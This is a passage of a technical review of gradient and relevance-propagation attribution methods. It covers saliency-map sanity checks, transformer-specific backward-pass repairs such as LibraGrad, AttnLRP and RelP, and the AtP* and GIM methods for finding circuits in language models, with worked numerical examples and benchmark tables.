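Some repairs for LRP restore part of the missing information. One uses a rule equivalent to input × gradient in the final fully connected layers and keeps an altered rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomising the weights then changed the maps, but mostly by making whole regions stronger or weaker while the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the convergence remained. Another repair subtracts a map for the other classes. Sixt and colleagues agree that this makes the result more sensitive to the class, but note that the maps being subtracted still converge.

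### Objections to the randomisation test

Critics have objected more to how the test measures a map's dependence on the network than to the idea that a map should depend on it. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) describe an early reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who showed that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. They also cite work by Kokhlikyan and colleagues in which the same method did well or badly depending on the network and the task.

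*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that contain both a shape and a digit to compare a network trained to recognise the shape, a network trained to recognise the digit, and a random network. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered to each trained network, and both produced maps that differed visibly from those of the random network. In an ordinary picture with only one object, even a correct map can look like a map of the whole picture.

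This shows that Guided Backpropagation depends on what a network has learned, but not that it can distinguish two classes within one network. Networks trained on different tasks can have different filters from the first layer upwards, and Nie and colleagues had already found that trained convolutional layers change the map.

Binder and colleagues, several of whom had also developed LRP, raise two deeper problems. The first is that noise gets the best possible score. Two maps of unrelated noise have an SSIM near zero, so a method with very noisy maps passes easily, whether or not those maps carry any information about the network. The gradient could have passed partly because of the noise that other researchers have tried to remove.

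The second problem is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. For example, one group of units might have activations ten times as strong as those of another group the same size. If random weights give the strong group a positive total contribution to a unit in the next layer, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Skip connections preserve even more of the network's behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have changed little.

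They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, but their objections do not explain the results for different classes. Comparing the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" involves no random weights, and a network that distinguishes the two must use some evidence differently for each.

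Zheng and colleagues also question the role of large activations. They started the backward pass from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, or only the weakest 10% of its nonzero ones. The two maps differed noticeably when the pass started from lower layers, but were practically the same when it started from higher layers, so large activations cannot be the whole explanation. For the z⁺ rule, though, this result follows from the rank-one argument, because the starting vector matters less the more layers the signal passes through.

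Recent work still uses the test but gives it a smaller role. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic for a new method, SplitLRP, and cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues. When the last three fully connected layers of a VGG16 were randomised, SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Sarpong and Commey still list altered backward rules as a cause of failed sanity checks and give Guided Backpropagation as their example.

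*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both the finished maps and the routes that the backward signal takes through the network. Once the top layer was randomised, the routes differed from the original ones about as much as the routes of two fully random networks differ from each other. Yet some maps kept their structure even after complete randomisation. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, one LRP variant's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals. So the backward calculation can depend on the weights even when the map shows little of that dependence. The paper acknowledges that this is still a failure for someone who sees only the map.

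### Why the maps do well when pixels are removed

The altered rules often beat the gradient on tests that remove pixels. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, and measured how far the prediction fell. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did clearly better than the gradient, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients. This roughly reverses the order from the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation also scored well above the input gradient in Muzellec and colleagues' ResNet50 results, which are discussed with grid patterns.

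These results are compatible with the failures. A pixel-removal test usually covers one class, and most ImageNet pictures show one main object, so a map that highlights the object will do well even if it would be the same for every other class. Zheng and colleagues add that high-scoring pixels feed many active units, so removing them inevitably disturbs the network. The altered rules also leave out background that doesn't activate the higher layers, which an ordinary edge detector cannot do.

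The test by Binder and colleagues probably also favours any map that highlights edges, because it replaces parts of the image with a blurred version, and blurring changes an edge far more than a patch of clear sky. In the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, which avoids judging a network on altered pictures it never trained on, Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking. But Integrated Gradients did about as badly, so that test does not separate the methods that ignore later layers from those that don't.

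*Playing the Network Backward* found the same split between tests on VGG-16. LRP-ε, a version of LRP that keeps negative contributions, was best at choosing which pixels to remove, yet its maps kept a rank correlation of 0.341 after complete randomisation. The cause may be different here, because LRP-ε is essentially input × gradient in a ReLU network without bias terms. Some of the remaining structure could therefore come from the image that the method multiplies in.

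Images with two objects show this weakness more clearly, provided the test uses the same network to produce an explanation for each object. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the failure went unnoticed for so long partly because MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet images usually contain only one class. They also note that the failure may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, where local details can be enough to predict the disease and there is no competing object.

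Zheng and colleagues suggest reading these maps as a picture of the information that reaches the decision rather than as a score for each pixel. To test this, they rescaled Guided Backpropagation maps to look like ordinary images and fed them back into a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 92.47% accurate. The classifier had been right more often on images where the evidence for its prediction stayed much the same than on images where that evidence changed a great deal. The maps could therefore help flag unreliable predictions, even if they cannot show which pixels favoured one class over another.

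## Products and normalisation layers in transformers

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation alter the backward pass to produce cleaner visualisations, whereas researchers working on transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image classifiers, alter it so that the input scores sum to the output. Input × gradient scores do not sum to a transformer's output because the network multiplies and divides quantities that depend on the same input. The method gives too much credit to products and passes almost none back through normalisation layers.

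### Why the scores add up in a ReLU network

The small network y = 3·ReLU(2x + 1) − 4 has a hidden value of 3 and an output of 5 at x = 1. The input and each bias get a score equal to their value times the derivative of the output with respect to them. The input gets 1·6 = 6, the bias inside the ReLU gets 1·3 = 3, and the final bias gets −4·1 = −4. The scores add up to the output, since 6 + 3 − 4 = 5.

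Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, proved that this works for any network made of linear layers, convolutions, average-pooling, skip connections and ReLUs, except at the points where a gate switches. For any fixed pattern of open gates, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and biases.

A scaling argument shows where this breaks down. Suppose that multiplying every input and bias by t multiplies the output by tᵏ. Differentiating with respect to t at t = 1 gives

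Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = k · f(x)

where the sum includes the biases. In a ReLU network, doubling everything doubles the output, so k = 1 and the scores add up to the output. If two such networks are multiplied together, k = 2 and the scores add up to twice the output. If one is divided by the other, k = 0 and the scores add up to nothing.

### A product counts its input twice

Transformers contain many products. To move information between positions, an attention head computes a query for the receiving position, and a key and a value for every position that can supply information. Multiplying the query by a key gives an attention score. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Queries, keys and values can all depend on the same input, so the head can multiply that input by itself.

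*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a scalar example of an attention score, with input X = 3, query weight W_Q = 4 and key weight W_K = 5.

1. The query is 3·4 = 12 and the key is 3·5 = 15, so the score is 12·15 = 180.
2. Setting X to zero makes both factors zero, so the true change is 180.
3. By the product rule, the derivative is 4·15 + 12·5 = 120.
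4. Input × gradient is therefore 3·120 = 360, twice the true change.

The first term in step 3 represents the effect of X through the query with the key held fixed, and the second represents its effect through the key with the query held fixed. Each accounts for the whole 180. The derivative is correct, and the error comes from using a slope to estimate a large change, as with saturation. Integrated Gradients gives 180 here but needs extra passes.

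The doubling can change the ranking of inputs because skip connections let some of the signal bypass the products. If every input went through the same products, the ranking would stay the same. For example, in y = 5x₁ + x₂² with both inputs at 3, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 15, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 9. Input × gradient gives 15 for x₁ and 18 for x₂, so it ranks x₂ first.

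### Ratios and LayerNorm

Division causes the opposite error. For example, x₁'s share of a total, x₁/(x₁ + x₂), is 0.75 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and it stays at 0.75 if both inputs double.

| | x₁ = 3 | x₂ = 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Input × gradient, denominator held constant | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Actual drop when the feature becomes 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | |

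Input × gradient gives x₁ a score only a quarter as large as the drop in the share that removing x₁ causes. Holding the denominator constant in the backward pass makes the score for x₁ exact and the total correct. However, it hides the effect of x₂, even though removing x₂ would raise the share to 1.

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, is a ratio of this kind. Transformers use it throughout to keep activations at a stable size. It takes the vector of numbers at one position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

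LN(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, doubling the vector changes nothing. For the vector (1, 1, 3, 3), the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the fourth output is 1. The scores for that output are:

| | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation held constant | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 2.25 | 1 |

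The individual scores can be nonzero, but they cancel when added together. Researchers usually add up the scores of all the numbers in a word's vector to get one score for the word, so whatever passes through LayerNorm contributes almost nothing to that total. Most of the total comes from routes that bypass LayerNorm.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that backpropagating through LayerNorm multiplies the total attribution by ε/(ε + σ²). With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 remains. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline is also unreliable here. With the same values, LayerNorm's output completes almost 99% of its rise in the first fiftieth of the path, which a 50-step approximation hardly samples.

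### From LRP to the first stop-gradients

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), whose z⁺ rule loses information about the class, requires each layer to pass on exactly as much credit, or relevance, as it receives. This conservation rule is completeness applied one layer at a time. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to score the pixels of images. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to score attention heads, stopping the backward pass at the layer that contained them.

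For a linear layer, the basic LRP rule distributes relevance like the z⁺ rule but keeps negative contributions, which gives the same scores as input × gradient. Ali and colleagues used this equivalence to rewrite input × gradient as an LRP rule for every layer of a transformer, then checked which layers conserved relevance.

Two kinds of layer did not conserve the total attribution. LayerNorm lost nearly all of it. Attention heads added or removed an amount that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the content of the tokens (the words or pieces of words at each position). Since the scores are computed from those same tokens, there is little reason to expect that covariance to be zero.

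The fix is a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. Ali and colleagues applied it to the standard deviation in LayerNorm and to the attention weights. Both layers then behave as linear layers, and ordinary input × gradient gives the LRP scores. In PyTorch, this takes one call to `detach()` in each place, and the backward pass is usually slightly faster because gradients are computed along fewer paths.

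They tested each change separately on text classifiers and on a transformer that takes molecular graphs as input. The results below come from an insertion test, which adds tokens or atoms back to an empty input, so higher scores are better.

| | SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Emotions in tweets | BACE molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
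| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| LayerNorm denominator constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement came from fixing LayerNorm. Freezing the attention weights alone made the result slightly worse on IMDB and BACE, although it helped a little once LayerNorm was fixed. The repair also brought the summed scores much closer to the output. On a digit classifier, the summed input × gradient scores had tended to fall as the class score rose. Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining gaps to the bias terms, which their method does not score.

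### Activation gates and gated products

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations of the 2022 rules did not cover the activation functions in the transformer's MLP blocks, the small feedforward networks between attention layers.

These blocks usually use GELU or SiLU rather than ReLU. Both multiply the input by a smooth gate between 0 and 1. For SiLU the gate is the sigmoid function σ(x), so the output is x·σ(x). This is another product in which both factors depend on the input. At x = 1 the output is 0.731, but input × gradient gives 0.928. Holding the gate constant gives x·σ(x) = 0.731, as conservation requires. The error shrinks when the gate is close to 1. At x = 5, the output is 4.97 and input × gradient gives 5.13.

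Many newer models also multiply two branches of the MLP block, as in SwiGLU. Freezing one branch would discard the input's effect through it, so the usual fix keeps both and halves the gradient through each. In the example with X = 3, halving turns 360 into the correct 180.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, applies the same idea to attention. It assigns half of the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values. It then propagates the weights' half back through the softmax to the attention scores and splits it equally between queries and keys. Unlike the 2022 rules, AttnLRP can therefore assign relevance to a token for attracting attention, as well as for the content the head copies from it.

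Mehri and colleagues proved that halving is one of many splits that make the scores add up. If the scores for each factor add up on their own, multiplying the gradient through one factor by a and through the other by b gives a complete attribution whenever a + b = 1. Halving (½ and ½) and freezing one factor (0 and 1) both meet this condition, so completeness is no basis for choosing between them.

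Their own method, LibraGrad, combines four changes to the backward pass:

| Layer | Forward calculation | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) | Hold the denominator constant |
| Attention | weighted average of values | Hold the weights constant |
| GELU or SiLU | x · gate(x) | Hold the gate constant |
| Gated product | f₁(x) · f₂(x) | Halve the gradient through each branch |

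With all four in place and the biases included, the scores add up exactly to the output. On 100 ImageNet images and seven vision models, the average gap between their sum and the output fell from 11.0 to 0.0.

### LibraGrad on image classifiers

To test whether the repaired scores rank image patches better, Mehri and colleagues ran a deletion test, tracking the classifier's accuracy as they removed patches. A black patch can still carry information, so they dropped the patches from the input entirely, which is possible with a transformer. The results below are for the vision transformer ViT-B on 1,000 images from each dataset. Each number is 100 minus the average accuracy during removal, so higher is better.

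| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-Hard | X-rays (MURA) | Pets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.5 | 52.4 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 26.9 |
| Input × gradient | 34.4 | 67.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 37.0 |
| Input × gradient with LibraGrad | 38.6 | 68.8 | 21.6 | 23.5 | 38.1 |
| AttnLRP | 38.5 | 70.8 | 22.8 | 30.3 | 40.6 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 80.1 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 48.1 |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | 63.1 | 87.6 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 62.8 |

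FullGrad+ adds together the input × gradient maps from every layer's input, along with the bias scores. LibraGrad raised FullGrad+'s average by 14.7 points. Plain input × gradient gained only 1.1 points on average and got worse on the X-rays.

ViT-B seems to be an unfavourable case for input × gradient. Across seven other models, most of them larger, LibraGrad raised the method's average from 30.7 to 45.1. The paper's tables contain other exceptions to the improvement it describes as universal. On DeiT3-H, for example, a Grad-CAM variant's score for matching the outlines of objects fell from 60.3 to 46.7 after the repair.

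The success of FullGrad+ also poses a problem for the theory behind LibraGrad. Completeness motivates LibraGrad's four changes, but FullGrad+ is not complete even with them, because each layer's map accounts for roughly the whole output and adding up the maps counts the output many times. The advantage of FullGrad+ over repaired input × gradient must come from combining layers.

Removing one repair at a time shows which of them matter. These results are for FullGrad+ on EVA2-S, a model that contains all four kinds of layer:

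| Repairs applied | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 71.7 |
| All except GELU/SiLU gates | 71.6 |
| All except gated products | 67.0 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| All except attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 |
| None | 48.0 |

Repairing LayerNorm matters most, as it did for Ali and colleagues. Repairing the activation gates hardly matters, which Mehri and colleagues attribute to the gates often being almost fully open or closed. With LayerNorm unrepaired, fixing attention lowered the score from 61.2 to 49.9, possibly because freezing the attention weights removes routes that partly made up for what LayerNorm had lost. Adding one of these rules can therefore make the map worse when another is missing.

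### RelP inside language models

Attribution patching has the same problem inside language models, since it multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula and replaced the gradient with the signal ρ from an LRP backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ρ

Relevance Patching still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The test of how well it predicts real activation patching used 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to work out who receives something. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a book to" with "John". The other prompt in each pair swaps the two people's roles. The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the measured effects for three kinds of activation. The residual stream is the running total to which every attention and MLP block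 adds its output.

| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| | RelP | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | Attribution patching | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| | RelP | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | Attribution patching | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| | RelP | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |
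| Qwen2-7B | Attribution patching | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| | RelP | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. A few very bad estimates can bring a correlation close to zero, so the initial value does not show that the gradient contained no information. The first MLP block is a likely source of such estimates. In GPT-2 Small, this block acts as an extension of the word embeddings, and linear estimates of its effect are known to be unstable.

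Jafari and colleagues list freezing attention weights as an option for transformers, but their appendix shows that they did not do this for any model. GPT-2 also has no gated products to halve. The gains on GPT-2 therefore come entirely from holding the LayerNorm denominators and the GELU gates constant, and are not evidence for freezing attention.

Qwen2-7B is the largest model they tested and has the weakest results. The layer types don't seem to be the reason, because RelP reached 0.981 for the MLP outputs of Qwen2-0.5B, a smaller model from the same family. They tested only one model of this size, so it is hard to say whether RelP gets worse with scale.

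They also used RelP to find the sparse autoencoder features that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Sparse autoencoders re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of mostly inactive, more interpretable units, called features. The features chosen by RelP preserved about as much of the model's behaviour as those chosen by Integrated Gradients with ten steps, using a fraction of the computation.

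### What freezing and halving leave out

Freezing attention weights hides how the head computed them. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with values 10 and 0, and gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It outputs 9, and with the weights frozen, all 9 units are attributed to the first token. The token that supplied the query gets no credit through this head. But if a different query would have swapped the weights, the output would have been 1, so 8 of the 9 units depended on the query. Edin and colleagues object to freezing for this reason, and their method, GIM, still backpropagates through the attention scores.

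AttnLRP keeps that route too, but this doesn't always improve its scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares each token's score with the change in a BERT text classifier's output when only that token is removed. On the SST film reviews, scores computed with frozen attention weights had a correlation of 0.52 with these changes, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were practically equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

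Whether AttnLRP or frozen attention does better on SST depends on the test. When You et al. removed tokens cumulatively and compared highest-scoring-first with lowest-scoring-first removal, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST, while frozen attention stayed ahead on IMDB. They also switched the rule one layer at a time. Freezing helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule was sometimes better in the early layers. This suggests that the softmax step adds error in some layers and useful information in others.

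Halving assumes that both factors depend on the input to the same extent. For example, in y = x·(x + 9) at x = 1, the second factor consists mostly of a bias. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 10 to 0. Plain input × gradient gives x a score of 11, which is close to this drop of 10. Halving gives x only 5.5 and assigns the other 4.5 to the bias, so the scores add up to the output but the score for x is much less accurate.

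The result can also depend on the order in which a program multiplies. You and colleagues use the product x₁x₂x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4, which equals 24:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Halving, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Input × gradient | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Actual drop when the feature becomes 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

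To see whether this matters in a trained network, they built a small attention model without a softmax, in which the order of multiplication doesn't affect the output. They trained it on MNIST digits and computed AttnLRP scores for both orders with the same weights. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and neither correlated above 0.08 with the effect of removing single pixels. Standard attention has a softmax between the products, which prevents free reordering, so the problem may be smaller there.

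The three-factor product also shows why completeness doesn't imply faithfulness. Removing any one factor removes the whole output of 24, so the true effects add up to 72, and no attribution that adds up to 24 can match them. Plain input × gradient breaks completeness here but gets all three effects right, whereas in the example with X = 3 it breaks completeness and gets the effect wrong. This is because the factors here come from separate inputs, while in the X = 3 example they come from the same one. The two cases can't be told apart from the sum of the attributions alone.

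Measurements on real networks show the same thing. On EVA2-S, Mehri and colleagues found that the sum of the scores differed from the output by 1,233 on average with the 2022 rules, but by only 8.9 with plain input × gradient. Yet the 2022 rules were much better at choosing which patches to remove, scoring 48.0 against 32.3 for input × gradient.

### The rules in use in 2026

Several recent papers use these rules as a standard tool. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP to score tokens during inference in a model that handles both images and text. *CRANE* (2026) uses transformer LRP rules to score MLP neurons in a multilingual model and find those that matter for one language.

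*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the AttnLRP approach to forecasting models. It multiplies each input by a gradient computed with modified local derivatives, then averages the absolute scores and uses them in place of the average squared gradient. This substitution needs some caution. The derivatives are modified because the ordinary gradient is thought to be misleading, so the modified gradient can rank inputs differently, and multiplying by the input changes the ranking further.

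*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP to look for neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects. It scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the LRP signal on a single prompt, so the implicit baseline is an activation of zero instead of the neuron's activation on a second prompt. The paper treats the scores as hypotheses about which neurons matter, to be checked by intervening on the model. It also compares them with scores from Integrated Gradients.

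That caution seems justified. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared RelP with a version of attribution patching based on Integrated Gradients, using six tasks and five language models. For the same prompt, the two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The sets of important components they found for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the components chosen by either method were chosen by both. The Integrated Gradients sets for two *different* tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

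This disagreement does not show which method is wrong, but RelP found components that were somewhat more specific to their task. Disabling the components RelP found for a task lowered accuracy on that task by 5.4 percentage points more than disabling those it found for another task. For the Integrated Gradients version, the difference was 0.7 points.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) avoid backward rules. They use gradient descent to learn an ordering of components such that the model keeps its behaviour when only the top-ranked components stay intact. On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, this method beat all the baselines they tested, including AttnLRP and GIM. Training takes many more passes than a single attribution, and it optimises something close to what the benchmark measures. Arora and colleagues regard this similarity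 to the benchmark as an advantage. They cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that an attribution method that is complete and linear (so that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores) can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes in its input.

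## Attention softmax, cancelling paths and curvature in language models

Freezing the attention weights discards every effect a component has through queries and keys. Plain attribution patching keeps those effects but often estimates them badly. The softmax can make the gradient of an important attention score almost zero, effects along different paths can nearly cancel, and a linear estimate ignores the curvature of everything downstream. Researchers have proposed fixes for all three problems, but some estimate the effect of changing one component alone, and others the effect of changing several together.

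### Two positions with the same information

Let aⱼ be a head's attention score for position j, and sⱼ the weight that the softmax gives that position. Let z be the output to explain, such as the logit of the predicted token, and let gⱼ be the derivative of z with respect to sⱼ. Edin and colleagues derive the gradient for a score as follows:

1. Raising aⱼ raises its own weight at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight sₖ at the rate sⱼsₖ.
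2. By the chain rule, ∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ sⱼsₖgₖ, where the sum covers every position except j.
3. The weights add up to 1, so 1 − sⱼ equals the sum of the other weights. Substituting that sum gives

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The gradient is therefore near zero if every position with a substantial weight affects the output in the same way, because moving weight between these positions does not change the output.

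Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0), the values are (1, 1, 0), and z is simply the head's output. (A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so the 0 stands for a tiny number.) Then g is (1, 1, 0), and the gradient for the first score is 0.5 · [0.5 · (1 − 1) + 0 · (1 − 0)] = 0. The second score's gradient is also zero. Yet the head gets all its information from these two positions:

| Scores removed | New weights | Output |
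|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, because the softmax makes up for a missing position by giving that position's weight to another. The same problem arises with the two redundant inputs in the section on saturation. The zero gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing one score, but it misleads someone who wants to know where the head gets its information.

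To look for self-repair in trained models, Edin and colleagues took the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by sⱼgⱼ. They kept the cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and all such positions had nearly equal values of g. They found 65 to 1,200 cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together generally changed the output by more than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. This confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often self-repair hides an important component, because the researchers selected cases that met its conditions.

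### Saturated attention weights

The gradient can also give a wrong estimate of the effect of changing a single score. Suppose a head attends to two positions with values 1 and 0, so that the first position's weight is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. This difference is −6 on the original prompt and would be 2 with the query from the other prompt. Patching the query raises the first position's weight from 0.002 to 0.881, so the head's output rises by 0.878. But the sigmoid's slope at −6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a rise of only 8 · 0.0025 = 0.02.

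Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with exact patching in the language model Pythia-12B and found that attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Their workflow patches only the top-ranked components exactly, so it can miss these queries and keys.

Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, and uses a gradient only from the attention weights onwards:

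estimated effect = Σₖ (s′ₖ − sₖ) · gₖ

where s′ₖ is the weight after patching. In the example, the first weight rises by 0.878 and its g is 1, so the estimate is exact. In a full model some error remains, because the estimate still treats the later layers as linear.

A simple version of this repair would be slow for keys, because every patched key changes the weights for every query. But changing one score doesn't change the ratios between the other weights, so a program can calculate all the new weights from a single number per query and key. The whole correction takes less computation than two forward passes.

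Recomputing the softmax does not reveal the joint effect in self-repair. In the three-position example, removing the first score changes the weights by (−0.5, 0.5, 0), so the estimate is −0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 0. This is correct for removing one score, and AtP* is designed to estimate the effects of single patches.

### Paths whose effects cancel

A component can affect the output directly, through the skip connections, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. If these effects have opposite signs, a small relative error in one of them can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so that patching the component changes the output by 1. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, its estimate of the total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

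AtP* includes a second repair for this problem, called GradDrop. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, so that at least one of the estimates leaves out the path responsible for the cancellation:

GradDrop estimate = 1/(L − 1) · Σ |estimate with one layer blocked|

where L is the number of layers and the sum covers each layer in turn. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

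Suppose the component is in the first of five layers and its whole indirect effect goes through the third. Blocking each layer in turn gives estimates of 0, 0.1, 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so GradDrop's estimate is 10.3/4 ≈ 2.6. This estimate is too high, but it moves the component up the ranking, where exact patching can correct it.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on Pythia-12B with a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in. The method greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects would produce such high ratios. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation also caused attribution patching to miss it, the opposing effects must both have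 been indirect.

GradDrop takes one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs reduces it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they suggest only the softmax repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

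AtP* can still miss components, so the paper that introduces it also provides a statistical check. The experimenter patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and compares the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect the ranking has missed.

### A flatter softmax in the backward pass

Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate joint effects. GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it divides the attention scores by a temperature above 1 before recomputing the softmax, which makes the weights more even. They use a temperature of 2, which makes the new weights proportional to the square roots of the old ones.

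Suppose the weights in the three-position example are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The ordinary gradient for the first score is 0.495 · 0.01 = 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the same formula gives 0.031, about six times as much. (Differentiating through the temperature too would halve every such gradient.) Removing the first score alone lowers the head's output by 0.01, while removing the first two lowers it by 0.99. GIM raises the gradient to reflect this joint effect. Edin and colleagues chose the rule by experiment, and there is no proof that it gives each score the right share of that effect.

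GIM also holds LayerNorm denominators constant and halves the gradient through products, as described in the previous section.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well a method finds circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a task. The methods score edges, the connections from one component to another. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. The benchmark keeps the top-scoring edges intact, replaces the activations on the rest with those from another prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains. It repeats this for circuits of different sizes and takes the area under the curve of remaining preference against circuit size.

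EAP-IG is a stronger version of EAP that borrows from Integrated Gradients. It averages the receiver's gradient over several points between the two prompts:

EAP-IG score = change in sender's output · average gradient at receiver's input

Everything moves from one prompt to the other together, so five points need only five backward passes, regardless of the number of edges. *When Attribution Patching Lies* also lists EAP-GP, a 2025 method designed to reduce saturation, as an alternative that improves circuit discovery.

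The table gives averages over 11 combinations of model and task:

| Method | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 |
| EAP | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.13 |

GIM beat EAP-IG on all 11. On the benchmark's other measure, which ranks edges by the absolute size of their scores, ignoring their sign, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling edges that support the answer from edges that oppose it.

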